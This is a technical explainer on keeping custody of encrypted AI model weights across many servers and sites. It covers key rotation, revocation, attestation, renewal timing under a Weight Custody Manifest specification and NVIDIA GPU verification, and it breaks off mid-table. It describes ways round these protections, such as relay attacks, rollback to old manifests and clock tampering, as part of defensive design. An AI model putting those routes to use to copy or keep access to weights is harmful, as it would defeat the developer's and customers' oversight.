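# Key rotation, revocation and anti-rollback controls for model weights held on many devices and moved between sites

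## What keeping custody of model weights involves

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model does. Anyone with a readable copy and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it for another purpose or pass it on. Keeping custody of weights means controlling who can do these things once copies have left the machines on which the developer trained the model. Copies have to leave because a model with many users runs on many servers, often in several data centres, some of which belong to other companies.

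An encrypted weight file is useless without the right key, so a developer can let the file move between sites and focus on guarding the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. The developer then has to decide which machines get the key, on what evidence and for how long, and what to do when it discovers that someone unauthorized controls one of them.

Weights need protection because they embody large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, which an attacker who takes them can exploit directly, according to a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute. Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A company that offers its model only over the internet can refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do either when the model runs on somebody else's server. A model of one terabyte (a trillion bytes) fits on a single portable drive, and copying it leaves the original in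 place, so the owner may not notice the theft. RAND expected protection to matter more as models become more capable.

### The chain of keys

Custody of encrypted weights usually involves four keys. The *data key* encrypts the weight files. It is symmetric, so the same key encrypts and decrypts, and with AES-256, a common cipher, it is 32 bytes long. The *wrapping key* encrypts the data key. A developer stores the encrypted weights together with the encrypted, or wrapped, data key, and whoever can use the wrapping key can recover the data key and then the weights. Having a separate wrapping key helps when access has to change, because the developer can wrap the same 32-byte data key under a different key without re-encrypting the huge weight files.

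The other two keys are private keys, each paired with a related public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one, and nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A *signing key* produces digital signatures. The developer uses it to sign the model file and the policy that lists who may run it. Any server can then use the public key to check that the developer approved exactly these bytes. An *attestation key* is kept inside a processor or a GPU (the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI), which uses it to sign statements about itself and the software running on it.

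The general reference on handling keys is Special Publication 800-57, *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its fifth revision, published in 2020, states that each key should generally serve only one purpose, partly because keys with different purposes need different lifetimes. If a firm used a single private key both to sign documents and to unlock wrapped data keys, it would have to destroy the key at the end of its term so that nobody could steal it and forge signatures, but it would also have to keep the key for years afterwards to open old files.

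A public key alone doesn't show who owns it, since anyone can generate a key pair and claim to be the developer. A *certificate* links the key to its owner. It contains the public key, an identifier for the owner, and a start and end date, and a certification authority signs it. For attestation keys, the chip's manufacturer usually acts as the authority, so that a server's owner cannot pass off a simulated chip as a real one. Barker and Barker (2025), in the draft sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management*, warn that anyone who obtains the authority's signing key can create fraudulent certificates and revocation lists.

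A *revocation list* names certificates that should no longer be accepted even though they have not expired. Revocation works only if the information reaches the machines that check certificates. According to Barker and Barker, the authority can either notify everyone who might be using the key or let them request the key's status. A machine that works offline from an old copy of the list will keep accepting a key that has since been revoked. Login tokens for cloud services have the same weakness. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, NIST and CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) concede that system-wide revocation is not always possible when a service can validate a token without contacting a central service.

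### What a server has to prove

Encryption on disk doesn't protect the weights while the model runs, because the chip has to compute with them unencrypted. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, is designed to keep the machine's operator and other software from reading what runs inside it.

A developer who has never seen the server needs evidence that such an area exists and that the right software is in it. The chip computes a *measurement*, which is a cryptographic hash of the software or firmware (the low-level software built into a device). A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and a well-designed hash function makes it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. The chip then signs the measurement with its attestation key to produce an *attestation*. The attestation normally includes a random number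 just chosen by whoever is checking it, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

A measurement identifies one exact build, so it is awkward to use for excluding all builds before a certain date. Manufacturers use a *security version number* to do this. They raise it whenever they fix a security flaw, and whoever checks the attestation can require a minimum. If a fix raised the number from 6 to 7, a policy that requires at least 7 excludes every earlier build without listing any of them.

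*Sealing* encrypts data so that only a particular device, in a given software state, can decrypt it. A server may seal its data key so that it can restart without asking for the key again. However, someone with access to the disk can put back an old sealed file, so designers often add a monotonic counter (a stored number that can only go up) to detect this.

To load the weights, a server first downloads the encrypted files and the signed policy and checks the signatures. It then starts its software inside the TEE, and the chip measures the software and signs the result. The server sends this attestation to a *key broker*, the service that decides whether to grant access. The broker checks the certificate behind the attestation key, looks for it on the revocation list, and compares the measurement and the security version number with the policy. If everything passes, the broker unwraps the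 data key and sends it over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The server cannot decrypt the weights until it has this key.

### Four events that custody has to survive

**A key grows old or leaks.** This can happen to any of the four keys, and the damage depends on which one. A leaked data key exposes every file the developer encrypted with it, and a leaked wrapping key exposes every data key wrapped with it. A thief with the signing key can sign an altered model, or a policy that admits the thief's own servers, though the key itself exposes no secrets. The leak also casts doubt on old signatures. Barker and Barker describe a message that arrives on day 1, signed with a key that someone steals on day 15. The recipient can still trust the message if it was kept safe the whole time, but that trust now rests almost entirely on the safekeeping rather than the signature.

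**When a device is compromised**, the attestation key matters most. An attacker who extracts it can sign false statements that a machine is well protected, and so have the data key sent to software running without protection. The developer has to revoke the attestation key's certificate and assume that the attacker knows any data key the device held.

Rollback means making a system accept an older version of its software, policy, model or stored state. It doesn't require a leaked secret, because the developer properly signed the old version and that signature is still valid. New encryption keys therefore don't prevent it. Revoking the signing key would, but it would also invalidate every good version signed with that key. A minimum version number is more precise because it rules out only the versions below it.

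**A device is lost.** When a device burns out or someone steals it, the owner loses its attestation key and any sealed data key. If the sealed copy was the only copy of the data key, even the owner can no longer read the encrypted weights. A backup prevents this, but Barker and Barker point out that keeping copies of a key in more places creates more chances to steal it. They accept archiving data keys and wrapping keys for as long as anyone needs to open the files. They discourage backing up signing keys in most cases and rule out archiving them, and an owner who loses a signing key can make a new pair. A stolen device also requires every step taken for a compromised one.

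### Changing a wrapping key and changing a data key

Suppose a 1 TB model is held at three sites with 64 servers each, 192 in all. Each site stores one encrypted copy of the files and has its own wrapping key, which the developer has used to wrap the data key. Assume a machine can read, re-encrypt and write back 5 gigabytes per second.

| Change | What the developer rewrites | Time for the encryption |
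|---|---|---|
| New wrapping key at one site | one data key, 32 bytes | negligible |
| New wrapping keys at all three sites | three wrapped copies of the data key, 96 bytes | negligible |
| New wrapping keys, if each server had its own | 192 wrapped copies, 6,144 bytes | negligible |
| New data key, one stored copy per site | 3 TB | 200 seconds per copy |
| New data key, if each server stored a copy | 192 TB | 200 seconds per copy, about 10 hours 40 minutes of machine time in all |

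The 200 seconds is 1,000 gigabytes divided by 5 gigabytes per second. Changing the data key processes about 31 billion times as many bytes as changing the wrapping keys. The usual wrapping method also adds an 8-byte integrity check to each wrapped key, which is too small to matter here.

Even so, 200 seconds is not long. NIST calls the cost of changing keys "painfully high" in some cases, such as very large or distributed databases and keys with a very large number of scattered holders. A model of this size is hardly large enough to qualify, but the number of holders is more of a concern. All 192 servers must get the new data key before the old files are deleted, and every backup must change too. If the developer re-encrypts centrally and ships the result, one copy takes 800 seconds over a 10-gigabit line. The developer also needs to know where every copy and every key is. Barker and Barker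 require an inventory of all long-term keys. They list a wrapping key shared by many parties and the data key of a large distributed database among the keys whose compromise is especially hard to recover from.

Changing the wrapping key takes much less work than changing the data key, so a developer will prefer to change only the wrapping key whenever that is enough. It is enough when the wrapping key has only expired, or when a site that never received the data key should no longer be able to get it, because in both cases nobody who should be shut out has ever held the data key.

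Changing the wrapping key is not enough once somebody has copied the data key. Suppose an administrator at one site copied the data key out of a faulty server in March, and the site got a new wrapping key in April. The data key itself has not changed, so the administrator can still read every encrypted copy at all three sites. A leaked wrapping key can also expose the data key, because anyone who kept an old wrapped copy of the data key can open it with the leaked key, whatever the site has done since. A leaked wrapping key therefore calls for a new data key as well, unless the developer is sure that nobody copied the wrapped data key.

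Changing the data key prevents the administrator from reading the copies that the developer has re-encrypted with the new key. Barker and Barker forbid encrypting anything more with a compromised key, but they allow its use under controlled conditions to decrypt what it already protects, so the developer can move the files to the new key. The administrator can still read any old ciphertext (encrypted data) kept from before the change, which is worse for weights than for most data. Changing the key to a customer database at least protects records added later, but re-encrypted weights are the same numbers as before, so the old copy is as good as the new one until the developer trains a better model. Changing the data key is therefore worth doing when an intruder may have the key but not yet the files, and it does not protect the weights from an intruder who already has both.

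No control over custody can recall a readable copy of the weights, and revocation only stops future releases of keys. A thief who has a readable copy can keep using it. Honest servers pose a milder version of the problem, because a server that already holds the data key in memory keeps running the model after the broker revokes its access, until somebody stops it or its software has to renew that access. How much a revocation achieves therefore depends largely on how soon it follows the compromise, and Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind.

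### How long a key should stay in use

Because some leaks go unnoticed, it makes sense to replace keys on a schedule. A key's *cryptoperiod* is the time during which legitimate users may use it. For symmetric keys, NIST splits this into a period for encrypting and a period for decrypting, which may continue after the encryption period ends. In December 2025, the fifth revision of NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* was the published version, and the sixth was a draft open for comment until February 5, 2026. The two revisions differ most on stored data, which includes model weights.

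| Key | Fifth revision (NIST) | Draft sixth revision (Barker and Barker) |
|---|---|---|
| Private signing key | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Public key that checks the signatures | several years | several years |
| Data key for stored files | under 2 years to encrypt, up to 3 more to decrypt | a limit on the amount of data; decryption for as long as the data must stay available or confidential |
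| Wrapping key for stored keys | under 2 years to wrap, up to 3 more to unwrap | a limit on the number of keys; unwrapping for as long as anyone needs them |

A developer encrypts a finished model once, in a few minutes, so the limit that matters for the data key is how long it may be used for decryption. Under the fifth revision, a model in service for more than about five years would need a new data key. The draft drops the fixed number of years and bases its advice on how much a single leak would expose. For example, it suggests limiting each data key to a single file or disk sector.

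For a 1 TB model, this could mean 200 files of 5 GB, each with its own data key. The wrapped keys would take 6,400 bytes per site, and re-encrypting one file would take a second. The security benefit is less clear, because a server that loads the whole model needs all 200 keys, and an attacker inside it gets all of them. Separate keys help when the developer splits the model across several servers and gives each server only the keys to its own part.

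Barker and Barker explain that the choice between one year and two depends mainly on the chance that somebody gets unauthorized access to the key in that time. The strength of the cipher has little effect on the suggested periods, which they call rough order-of-magnitude guidelines. The factors they list include the number of copies of a key, where those copies are, and staff turnover. A data key shared by 192 servers has many copies on many machines, which is a reason to change it sooner. But each replacement is also a chance to make mistakes. Where people carry keys by hand, frequent changes can expose more keys than they protect, so fewer, well-controlled changes may be safer.

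Other fields have shortened the terms of exposed signing keys. NIST and CISA now recommend at most 90 days of active use for keys that sign login tokens in high-impact federal cloud systems, Biometric Update reports. This limit does not carry over directly to model files, because a login token typically expires within hours, while a model's signature must remain checkable for as long as anyone runs the model. A short term also does not help if the checking software is faulty. In the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft, a validation failure let attackers use a consumer signing key to forge tokens for business accounts.

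Neither revision has an entry for attestation keys. The nearest entry is probably the one for private keys that a party uses to prove its identity, which both revisions suggest using for one to two years. Data-centre hardware often stays in service longer than that, and a server's owner usually cannot replace the secret from which the manufacturer builds the chip's identity. For these keys, revocation and minimum version numbers must provide much of the protection that other keys get from scheduled replacement.

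## Renewable access to weights under the Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing (running programs inside TEEs), published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for weights that a developer hands over to a customer's own hardware. Under the WCM, a server has to keep renewing its access to the data key. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's Chief Platform Officer, described the design that month in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

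According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, demand for the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) comes from customers who insist on running models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's jurisdiction. A contract can forbid these customers to copy the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it. Confidential computing usually protects a customer's data from the service provider, whereas Siddique says WCM protects the model from the customer, including the customer's own administrators.

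OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the idea. In June OPAQUE (2026) launched a platform that runs AI agents inside TEEs, and in July it joined the foundation that later published Siddique's article. WCM is still a developer preview below version 1.0, so its details may change. Most of the evidence about how well it works comes from OPAQUE.

### How a server gets the data key

Suppose a bank wants to run the 1 TB model from the earlier example on 64 servers of its own. The developer, which WCM calls the *builder*, first approves a serving image, the complete software that loads the model and answers requests. The builder then writes a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the data key. These include the measurements of the approved images and the hardware evidence that a server must supply.

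The builder and the *custodian*, the party that operates the key broker, must both sign the manifest, so neither can approve a new image alone. The signatures don't protect the builder from a dishonest custodian, because a custodian that can use the wrapping key can unwrap the data key without consulting any manifest. If the bank were its own custodian, the builder would lose most of the protection, unless the broker ran in a TEE that the builder had checked.

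The custodian then *pins* the manifest by storing its identity at the broker, so that the broker applies only that manifest. Otherwise a bank administrator could write a manifest that admits an altered image, sign it with two new keys and send it with the request, and both signatures would be mathematically valid.

After this preparation, a release goes as follows:

1. The server starts the serving image inside a TEE and asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
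2. The software in the TEE generates a key pair for this exchange, called the transport key. The private half never leaves the TEE.
3. The processor signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the measurement of the serving image and the public half of the transport key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU supplies evidence tied to the same challenge.
4. The broker checks the evidence as described earlier, with the pinned manifest as its policy. It refuses the request if anything fails to match.
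5. The broker encrypts the data key with the transport public key and sends it. Only the software in the TEE can decrypt it.

The challenge rules out old evidence, and the transport key prevents a relay attack. Suppose the bank has an unaltered server A and an altered server B. B asks the broker for a challenge, passes it to A, and forwards A's valid evidence to the broker. Without the transport key, the broker might then send B a data key that B could use. The transport key prevents this because the broker encrypts the data key so that only A can decrypt it. B can't substitute its own transport key because A's processor has signed the original.

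This part of WCM resembles existing practice. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes an exchange that also uses a fresh random number and evidence from both the processor and the GPU.

### Renewal and lapse

Under WCM, a server's permission to hold the data key expires after a set time. The *runtime*, the serving software inside the TEE, must renew the permission before then. If it doesn't, the specification requires it to stop serving and wipe the key.

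Checking only at startup gives much weaker control. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test for a model key that the provider has disabled, and the expected result is that decryption fails during boot or startup. With no other check, a server that ran for three months between restarts could keep using a disabled key for up to three months.

The broker can't delete the key inside a TEE, because the TEE blocks outside access. The runtime has to do the stopping and wiping itself, so renewal works only while the runtime still executes the approved code. An intact runtime will shut down as the builder intended when the bank's licence ends, or when researchers publish a flaw in the processor's firmware that nobody at the bank has exploited yet. But an intruder who has taken over the runtime can disable the timer or copy out the data key and the weights before the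 permission expires. Repeating the attestation at every renewal may not reveal the intruder, because processors typically measure a program when it starts, and exploiting a bug in it later doesn't change the measurement.

In his Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. Python may copy a value as it works and leave the copies in memory until something overwrites them, so a production runtime needs lower-level code that finds and overwrites each copy.

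The decrypted weights are a larger problem, because they fill a terabyte of GPU memory and wiping a 32-byte key leaves them intact. A builder would want the runtime to clear them too. The runtime also shouldn't keep a sealed copy of the data key on disk, because the bank's administrators could restore it from a backup after access lapses.

### How long a revoked server can keep serving

Let *I* be the longest time that the runtime may go between renewals, *g* any grace period that the parties allow after a missed renewal, and *e* the most that the runtime's clock can fall behind in that time. Suppose the broker renews a server's permission at noon and the custodian revokes it a second later. The runtime doesn't have to contact the broker again until the permission is about to run out, and the bank can block the connection even then. The runtime stops when its own clock shows that *I* + *g*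 has passed, which may be up to *e* too late. The longest time that a revoked server can keep serving is therefore

*T* = *I* + *g* + *e*

The parties configure the interval. With an interval of 10 minutes, no grace period and a clock that may be 30 seconds slow, *T* is 10 minutes 30 seconds. A five-minute grace period would raise it to 15 minutes 30 seconds. The usual delay is shorter, because a runtime that can reach the broker stops as soon as the broker refuses a renewal. If the runtime renews every 10 minutes, a revocation at a random moment takes effect after 5 minutes on average.

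For the limit to hold, the runtime should count from when it sent the request, since the broker can't have approved the renewal before then. If it counted from when the broker's answer arrived, the bank could delay the answer by an hour and gain an extra hour of service.

*T* starts only when the broker learns of the revocation, which may be long after the break-in. If the bank takes three days to notice that someone has stolen an administrator's password, the thief can use the model for three days and about 10 minutes. Shortening the interval from 10 minutes to one minute would reduce that total by only 0.2%. If the broker downloads the manufacturer's revocation lists once a day, a newly revoked processor may keep its access for up to a day longer.

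### What a broker outage costs

A runtime can't distinguish a renewal that failed because the broker crashed or a cable broke from one that failed because the bank blocked the connection on purpose to keep a revoked server running. It has to respond to all of these in the same way, so *T* is also the longest that an honest server can keep serving after the broker fails. A grace period that protects honest customers from outages also gives a dishonest customer the same extra time to run a revoked server.

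The table shows the effect on the bank's 64 servers, again with no grace period and a clock error of 30 seconds. The last column leaves out the clock error and assumes that renewals are spread evenly over time and that each server renews just before its permission expires.

| Renewal interval | Latest stop after a revocation or a broker failure | Renewals per day | Servers that an 8-minute outage stops |
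|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute 30 seconds | 92,160 | 64 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 30 seconds | 9,216 | about 51 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 30 seconds | 1,536 | about 9 |
| 1 day | 1 day 30 seconds | 64 | usually none |
| 1 week | 1 week 30 seconds | about 9 | usually none |

An outage longer than the interval stops essentially every server, and a shorter one can still stop many. Renewing early reduces the number stopped. If each runtime first tries to renew after 5 minutes of a 10-minute interval, and keeps trying, an outage of less than 5 minutes stops no servers and an 8-minute outage stops about 38 instead of 51. *T* stays the same. The broker has to answer twice as many requests, but 18,432 small messages a day is a light load.

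A server that has stopped also needs time to resume, because it has wiped its data key and must go through the whole key release again. If it cleared the weights too, it must decrypt 1 TB again, which takes 200 seconds at the speed assumed earlier.

The custodian can make outages rarer by running several brokers. But each broker can release the data key, so an attacker has more targets, and a revocation has to reach every broker before it is fully effective.

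The bank has its own reason to worry about who runs the broker. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), from a US non-profit that does research for the government, considers an attacker who has compromised or coerced a cloud provider's or hardware vendor's verification service and can withhold approvals or approve evidence that should have failed. Someone who controlled a WCM broker could do the same. With a 10-minute interval, withholding renewals would shut down all 64 of the bank's servers in 10 minutes 30 seconds. A customer that depends on the model must therefore trust the custodian not to cut off access.

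### Clocks and disconnected sites

The renewal deadline is useless if the customer can slow or stop the clock. Administrators can normally set the clock on a machine they run, and a runtime whose clock always reads 12:05 will never reach a deadline of 12:10. Siddique's Agentic AI Foundation article leaves deployment teams to connect the runtime to "a suitable time source."

The broker can include the current time in each signed renewal. Between renewals, the runtime can count ticks of a hardware counter, provided the processor prevents the host's software from altering it. An ordinary quartz clock may drift by about 50 parts per million, or 0.03 seconds in 10 minutes and 30 seconds in a week, so tampering is a greater concern than natural drift.

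An administrator can also pause a virtual machine. While paused, the runtime can't serve the model or wipe its key, so the key stays in the TEE's protected memory until the machine resumes or loses power. *T* therefore limits how long a revoked server can serve the model, but not how long the key exists.

Short renewal intervals are harder to use at disconnected sites. If a site can contact the broker only once a week, the interval has to be at least a week, and a revoked server there can keep serving for that long. A broker inside the site would allow shorter intervals. In the flow NVIDIA describes, the model provider loads its keys and release policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. If a WCM broker also ran there, servers could renew every 10 minutes without an outside connection, and a server stolen from the building would soon have to stop serving.

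The drawback is that the builder can't revoke anything until the news reaches the broker on the site. If the bank controls whether the news gets through, there is no limit on how long it can keep using the model. The builder could restore a limit by requiring the local broker to renew its permission every week, with a signed message that somebody carries in on a disk. The longest delay would then be one week for the broker, plus 10 minutes for the server, plus the errors of both clocks.

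### New images, new models and old manifests

Even a small security patch to the serving image produces a measurement that the current manifest doesn't list. The builder has to review the patched image and list its measurement in a new manifest. Both parties sign this manifest, and the custodian pins it at the broker.

The bank won't want to restart all 64 servers at once. Because a manifest can accept several measurements, the parties can make the change in two stages. They first pin a manifest that accepts both the old and the patched image. After the last server has moved to the patched image, they pin another manifest that accepts only the patched image. If the broker checks renewals against the latest pinned manifest, any server that still runs the old image will stop within *T*.

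A new version of the model needs a new manifest too, because the manifest identifies the weights. The new version should also have its own data key. Otherwise, a server that received the key for the old model could use it to decrypt the new one.

The old manifest still has valid signatures, so an administrator could try to roll back to it. Suppose the first manifest accepted an image with a flaw that lets administrators read the weights, and the second manifest dropped that image. An administrator who kept the flawed image could start it again and send the broker the first manifest. Pinning blocks this because the broker applies the second manifest whatever the administrator sends. Siddique points out in his Agentic AI Foundation article that valid signatures don't give authority to a policy supplied by the requester.

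This protection depends on an up-to-date pin. The custodian might leave the first manifest pinned because some customers are slow to upgrade, or might restore the broker from a backup made before the change. In either case, the broker would accept the flawed image, and every signature would pass. Neither a signature nor a pinned identity shows which of two manifests is newer.

Makers of small internet-connected devices face the same problem with firmware. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, describes a firmware manifest, which is likewise a short, protected document that tells a device about the image it should install. A common remedy for rollback is to number the manifests and keep the highest accepted number in a monotonic counter, which a restored backup can't lower. Pinning alone isn't enough to prevent rollback,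 so a custodian who adopts WCM should find out whether its broker keeps such a counter.

Operators also have good reasons to go back to an older image. If the patched image crashes under heavy load, the bank will want the previous one back within minutes. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to capture the new measurements, approve the policy change and "preserve rollback values" when a software image changes. The safer way to allow a rollback is to issue a third manifest, with a higher number, that lists the previous image again. The builder and the custodian then have to agree to the rollback, so an administrator can't do it alone.

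### What OPAQUE has tested

For his Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique ran a public example with version 0.28.2 of WCM's software development kit (SDK). The example signs a manifest with both parties' keys, pins it and makes two requests, each with a fresh challenge. The broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement because the manifest didn't list it. The example used no TEE. Help Net Security reports that the broker and the server software run in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The example therefore tests the policy decision but not the encrypted delivery that defeats relaying.

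The SDK also includes 91 conformance checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from other models. The reference software passed all 91, but Siddique calls this a self-test, not an independent certification. The checks use synthetic certificates in place of the chip manufacturers' real ones and omit the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. This omission is a serious gap for AI, because the GPU performs most of the computation on the decrypted weights. The checks will be more useful when other companies write their own brokers and need to test whether those brokers make the same decisions.

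OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 GPU and separate AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence that the release works with genuine attestations, though nobody outside OPAQUE appears to have repeated them. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the SDK produced identical output across 5,948 files. This should help reviewers confirm that the software matches its source code, but not that the hardware is secure.

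WCM is meant for customers who may own the machines and can open them, whereas cloud customers have no physical access to the provider's machines. In another article for the Agentic AI Foundation, on a related use of TEEs, Siddique writes that the threat model for attestation covers a remote attacker or a rogue administrator, but not someone who physically has the machine and may be able to extract its attestation key.

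The *Confidential Inference Paper* from the AI developer Anthropic notes that, even on sound hardware, the protection depends on what the approved image can do with the weights, to which it needs full access. If the builder approves an image with a function that exports the weights, attestation won't prevent anyone from using that function. The builder has to find such functions before signing the manifest, including ones that are easy to overlook, such as a debugging tool or a crash report that includes the contents of memory.

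Others are there on purpose. If the bank wants to fine-tune the model on its own records, the image needs a way to save the new weights. The builder could have the image encrypt them with a data key the broker controls before they leave the TEE, and could issue a separate manifest for the fine-tuned model.

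## Accepting and rejecting GPUs and firmware in NVIDIA's reference architecture

A Weight Custody Manifest can require evidence from a GPU, but OPAQUE's conformance checks do not cryptographically verify that evidence. NVIDIA describes this verification in two reference architectures (recommended designs) for running proprietary models on a customer's own machines, both last updated on June 1, 2026. One covers virtual machines, and the other covers Kubernetes, which distributes packaged software across many servers. In both, the model runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, a virtual machine inside a TEE provided by the processor, and the GPU keeps the weights in a protected part of its own memory.

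NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties. The *model provider* has the same role as WCM's builder. The *platform operator*, such as the bank in the earlier example, runs the servers and installs firmware. A *key-release authority*, roughly WCM's custodian, keeps the list of acceptable measurements, and its *verifier* checks the evidence for the key broker.

### The GPU's identity and measurements

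During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into each GPU and issues a certificate for that key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces how a verifier uses this certificate, which is part of a chain of five. From bottom to top, the chain contains certificates for the GPU's attestation key (signed with the device identity key), the device identity key, NVIDIA's provisioning authority and the GPU model, then NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the bottom two and its driver supplies the rest. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.

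The verifier then asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of these certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which checks individual certificates without downloading a whole revocation list. The answer is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier reports whether the signed answer contains the random number from its own query. A match rules out an old answer. The sample query in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* omits the random number and doesn't verify the answer, so a system that releases keys shouldn't use it.

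If the certificates pass, the verifier requests the GPU's attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver (the software through which the virtual machine controls the GPU) and the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU).

NVIDIA publishes the expected hashes, or *reference values*, in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). Each driver or VBIOS version has its own file, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. The verifier downloads the files for the versions in the report, checks their signatures and certificates, and compares the hashes with the reference values. If any hash differs, the GPU fails verification.

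A match shows that the GPU runs a genuine copy of the version it reports, but that version may be years old. Secure boot makes the GPU refuse firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but Gu and colleagues point out that it can't guarantee that the firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it. An old driver with a known flaw will therefore pass unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate on the driver's reference file or the key-release policy excludes that version.

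The verifier's output includes the driver and VBIOS versions, so a policy can check them. A list of accepted drivers is safer than a minimum version, because NVIDIA maintains several driver series at once and a patched release in an older series can have a lower number than a flawed release in a newer one. The Kubernetes configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* checks the GPU against NVIDIA's reference files and preloads measurements for the CPU platform. A model provider that starts from this template will probably have to add its own rule about driver and VBIOS versions.

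### Checking the CPU and GPU together

A GPU's report contains nothing about the program that sends weights to the GPU. The virtual machine receives the data key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over a connection that the host can monitor. The driver, which runs in the virtual machine, negotiates session keys with the GPU to protect the weights on that connection. Someone who controls the virtual machine therefore gets the data key, the weights and the session keys, even if the GPU is sound. In the documentation for its own attestation service, Intel recommends combined CPU and GPU evidence because a GPU's TEE relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data that passes between them.

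CPU evidence alone is not enough either, because an approved virtual machine could be connected to a GPU with its confidential mode switched off. An administrator on the host could then read the weights from the GPU's memory.

The two sets of evidence must also come from the same machine. As in WCM, the virtual machine collects CPU and GPU evidence for a single random challenge, but a GPU in another building could answer the same challenge. The verifier relies on the approved software in the virtual machine to collect the report from the GPU it will use, so an attacker who can forge the CPU's evidence can also present a report from another machine's GPU. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard format for combined results from Intel virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The format is for cases where a verifier must establish that the CPU, the virtual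 machine and the GPUs are cryptographically bound together before anyone releases a key.

### Withdrawing a device, a version or an image

A GPU can lose access to the key because of a problem with the individual device, its firmware or driver, or the software that serves the model. The remedies differ in who can apply them and how many machines they affect.

| Withdrawal | Typical reason | Who can do it | Machines affected |
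|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's certificate | Someone has extracted the GPU's secret key | NVIDIA | That GPU, wherever a verifier checks its status |
| A driver or VBIOS version | The version has a security flaw | NVIDIA for everyone, or the model provider for its own weights | Every GPU that runs the version |
| A workload image | The serving software has a flaw, or a new image replaces it | The model provider | Every server that starts the image |

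An update can't repair a GPU whose device identity key has leaked, because the key is burned into the chip. Only NVIDIA can revoke the GPU's certificate. It could also revoke a certificate higher in the chain, but this would reject every GPU below it, including uncompromised ones. A model provider that learns of a stolen GPU can act without waiting for NVIDIA. The verifier's output includes a unique identifier for each GPU, so the provider can have the key-release authority refuse to release keys to the stolen one.

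When NVIDIA withdraws a driver or VBIOS version, it revokes the certificate on the reference file, but the GPUs remain trustworthy. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who encounter a revoked certificate to switch to an unrevoked version. NVIDIA can also place a certificate on hold, which is a reversible revocation, and the verifier then adds a warning. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists supported combinations of firmware and drivers, has a column for certificates on hold. The key-release policy should state whether a GPU with this warning may receive the key, because a hold has no effect if the policy ignores the warning.

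Withdrawing a workload image doesn't involve NVIDIA. The Kubernetes design measures the workload image separately from the virtual machine's operating system, so the provider can withdraw a faulty serving program and keep the rest. However, in the Kubernetes flow that NVIDIA describes, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the reference values, including those for the workload image. A dishonest operator could register an altered image. The provider therefore needs either to make the final decision on which registered images may receive its key, or to have an equivalent of the two signatures that WCM requires.

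Both designs release the key at startup, so none of these withdrawals affects a workload that already has it. The provider can ask the bank to restart the server, and the GPU can then delete its session keys and wipe its memory during the reset. But a bank that wants to keep the model can refuse. WCM's renewals would limit the delay before a withdrawal takes effect if each one repeated the GPU checks.

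NVIDIA also describes *emergency disablement*, which stops key release even for approved workloads. It is useful when the provider suspects a compromise but doesn't yet know which component is at fault. NVIDIA asks for a record of who disabled key release, why, what it affected and how recovery is approved.

### A firmware update on 64 servers

Suppose the bank's 64 servers run VBIOS version A, and NVIDIA fixes a flaw in version B. The bank first checks that NVIDIA supports version B with its driver and has published a reference file for it. NVIDIA lists a failed search for a reference file among the common errors. The bank also tries version B on a spare server, using a test key that protects nothing. The update then has four stages:

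1. The model provider adds version B to the release policy, which now accepts both A and B.
2. The bank updates eight servers at a time. It shuts down their virtual machines, installs version B on every GPU, resets the GPUs and restarts. Each server then passes attestation, obtains the key and decrypts the weights. The other 56 servers keep serving.
3. After the eighth batch, the key-release authority confirms from its logs that all 64 servers have received the key while running version B.
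4. The provider removes version A from the policy and tests that the broker refuses a server that runs it.

| Situation | Policy accepts | Servers on A / on B | Servers that could restart and get the key | Would a server put back on A get the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | A | 64 / 0 | 64 | Yes |
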